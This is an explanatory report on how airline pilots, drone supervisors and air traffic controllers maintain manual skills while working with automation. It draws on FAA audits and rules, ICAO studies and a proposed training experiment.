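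None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. One pilot who conducted tests for the FAA said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can". Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots use automation 90 percent of the time, but nobody had checked this across the industry. Only two of the nine airlines analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot.

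The auditors asked the FAA to define measures of monitoring that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The agency refused to base training on metrics, but promised guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017 and published *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) that month. Airlines can use a description of duties to write a course, but not to tell whether the course makes pilots better at monitoring.

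The binding US requirements come from a training rule that the FAA issued in 2013, with compliance due in 2019. Airline pilots must practise hand-flown departures and arrivals, slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, and recovery from stalls, upsets and bounced landings. The rule also requires the pilot who is not flying to monitor the aircraft. Airlines must include monitoring in their procedures and in simulator sessions that represent normal flights, but they need not grade it separately. The 2022 guide goes further on both manual flying and monitoring, but it is advisory. The FAA still listed it as active in October 2025.

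European guidance on hand flying is also voluntary. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a summary by the flying school Swan Fly, an EASA safety bulletin encourages airlines to include manual practice in training and, where appropriate, on ordinary flights.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, has studied automation dependency worldwide. In 2019, the ICAO assembly received a proposal to review whether existing training prepares co-pilots adequately and to recommend ways to keep up manual skills. ICAO later published the study as Circular 361. The United States and IFALPA's *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence Through Modification to ICAO Competency-Based Training*, a paper for the 2025 assembly, reports that the study found concerns with how manual and automated flight are handled in both training and operations.

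The paper uses this finding to criticise competency-based training, in which instructors grade broad abilities, such as managing the flight path, as well as individual manoeuvres. The United States and IFALPA argue that no trials have compared ICAO's version with conventional training, and that instructors grade the same performance differently. Inconsistent grading would also make it hard to tell whether a new course had improved anything. IFALPA represents pilots and has a stake in how airlines test them, but the request for a comparison is reasonable.

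Of the 67 countries that answered an ICAO survey in 2023, 52 percent had not implemented the method, and only 10 percent had implemented more than half of it. Automation dependency was still among the subjects of ICAO's training panel in 2026, according to Straume's *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* (2026). IFATCA (2026), the air traffic controllers' federation, reports that the panel was also drafting changes to the international licensing and training standards.

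### More hand flying, and its risks

People can maintain a skill by using it at work. The FAA encourages airlines to let pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, when the captain judges conditions suitable. Bad weather, heavy traffic, fatigue, a technical fault or an inexperienced crew are reasons to leave the autopilot on. The agency advises against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number.

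Pilots can get very different amounts of hand-flying practice. A long-haul pilot who makes 60 flights a year in crews of four that share the landings equally would make 15 landings. With five minutes of hand flying before each landing, that is 75 minutes of practice a year. At the same rate, a short-haul pilot who makes 400 flights a year and lands every second one would get almost 17 hours.

Airlines can also discourage hand flying without banning it. One of the nine airlines in the 2016 audit allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said that pilots rarely, if ever, flew in one. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that some pilots avoid hand flying because they fear that their airline's flight data monitoring will flag a deviation.

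That fear has some basis, since Casner's pilots missed more speeds and altitudes when they flew by hand than when they used the autopilot. On a real flight, a 300-foot error could bring the aircraft too close to another. Hand flying also leaves the pilot less attention for traffic and weather, and gives the other pilot more to do.

The best compromise depends on which skill pilots need to practice. With the autopilot on, they can estimate the top of descent or follow the aircraft's position on a chart with almost no extra effort, and this exercises the skills that seem to fade fastest. Hand flying without the flight director makes sense on a clear day at a quiet airport. Instrument failures are best practiced in the simulator, where a pilot can let the aircraft stall and learn from it. More hand flying with the flight director on is the easiest change for an airline to make, but it mostly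 exercises the skill that pilots retain best.

### Supervisors who never did the job by hand

All the pilots in Casner's study had learned to fly by hand before they learned to supervise a computer. The researchers warned that their findings might not hold for pilots whose early training puts less emphasis on hand flying. A refresher course can only maintain skills that pilots have already learned.

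Many drone supervisors are in the second position. Under the FAA's proposed rules, flight coordinators would not need a pilot certificate. The US Army has shown that people without a flying background can do such work by training enlisted soldiers to operate large drones. The US Air Force has relied mainly on qualified pilots. Comparing the two services' accident records cannot isolate the effect of flying experience, because the services have used different aircraft, controls and amounts of automation.

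The value of manual experience probably depends on what the supervisor has to do after a failure. If a delivery drone has no hand controls and lands itself when it loses contact, skill with a control stick is useless. The supervisor still needs to know how wind drains the battery and what the drone will do next, but can learn both without flying one.

Air traffic controllers are less able to do without manual experience, because if an arrival scheduler fails, aircraft keep arriving and controllers have to sequence them. Manual experience may also help while the scheduler is working. Controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth came to rely on their scheduler after comparing its advice with their own decisions, and a controller who has only ever followed the scheduler has no decisions of their own to compare with its advice.

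These arguments rest on how the jobs work, and an experiment could test them. Researchers could train one group of novices to sequence traffic by hand before using a scheduler, train another group only with the scheduler, and switch the scheduler off for both groups several months later. Both groups would need the same total training time, because sequencing by hand leaves less time to learn how the scheduler behaves.
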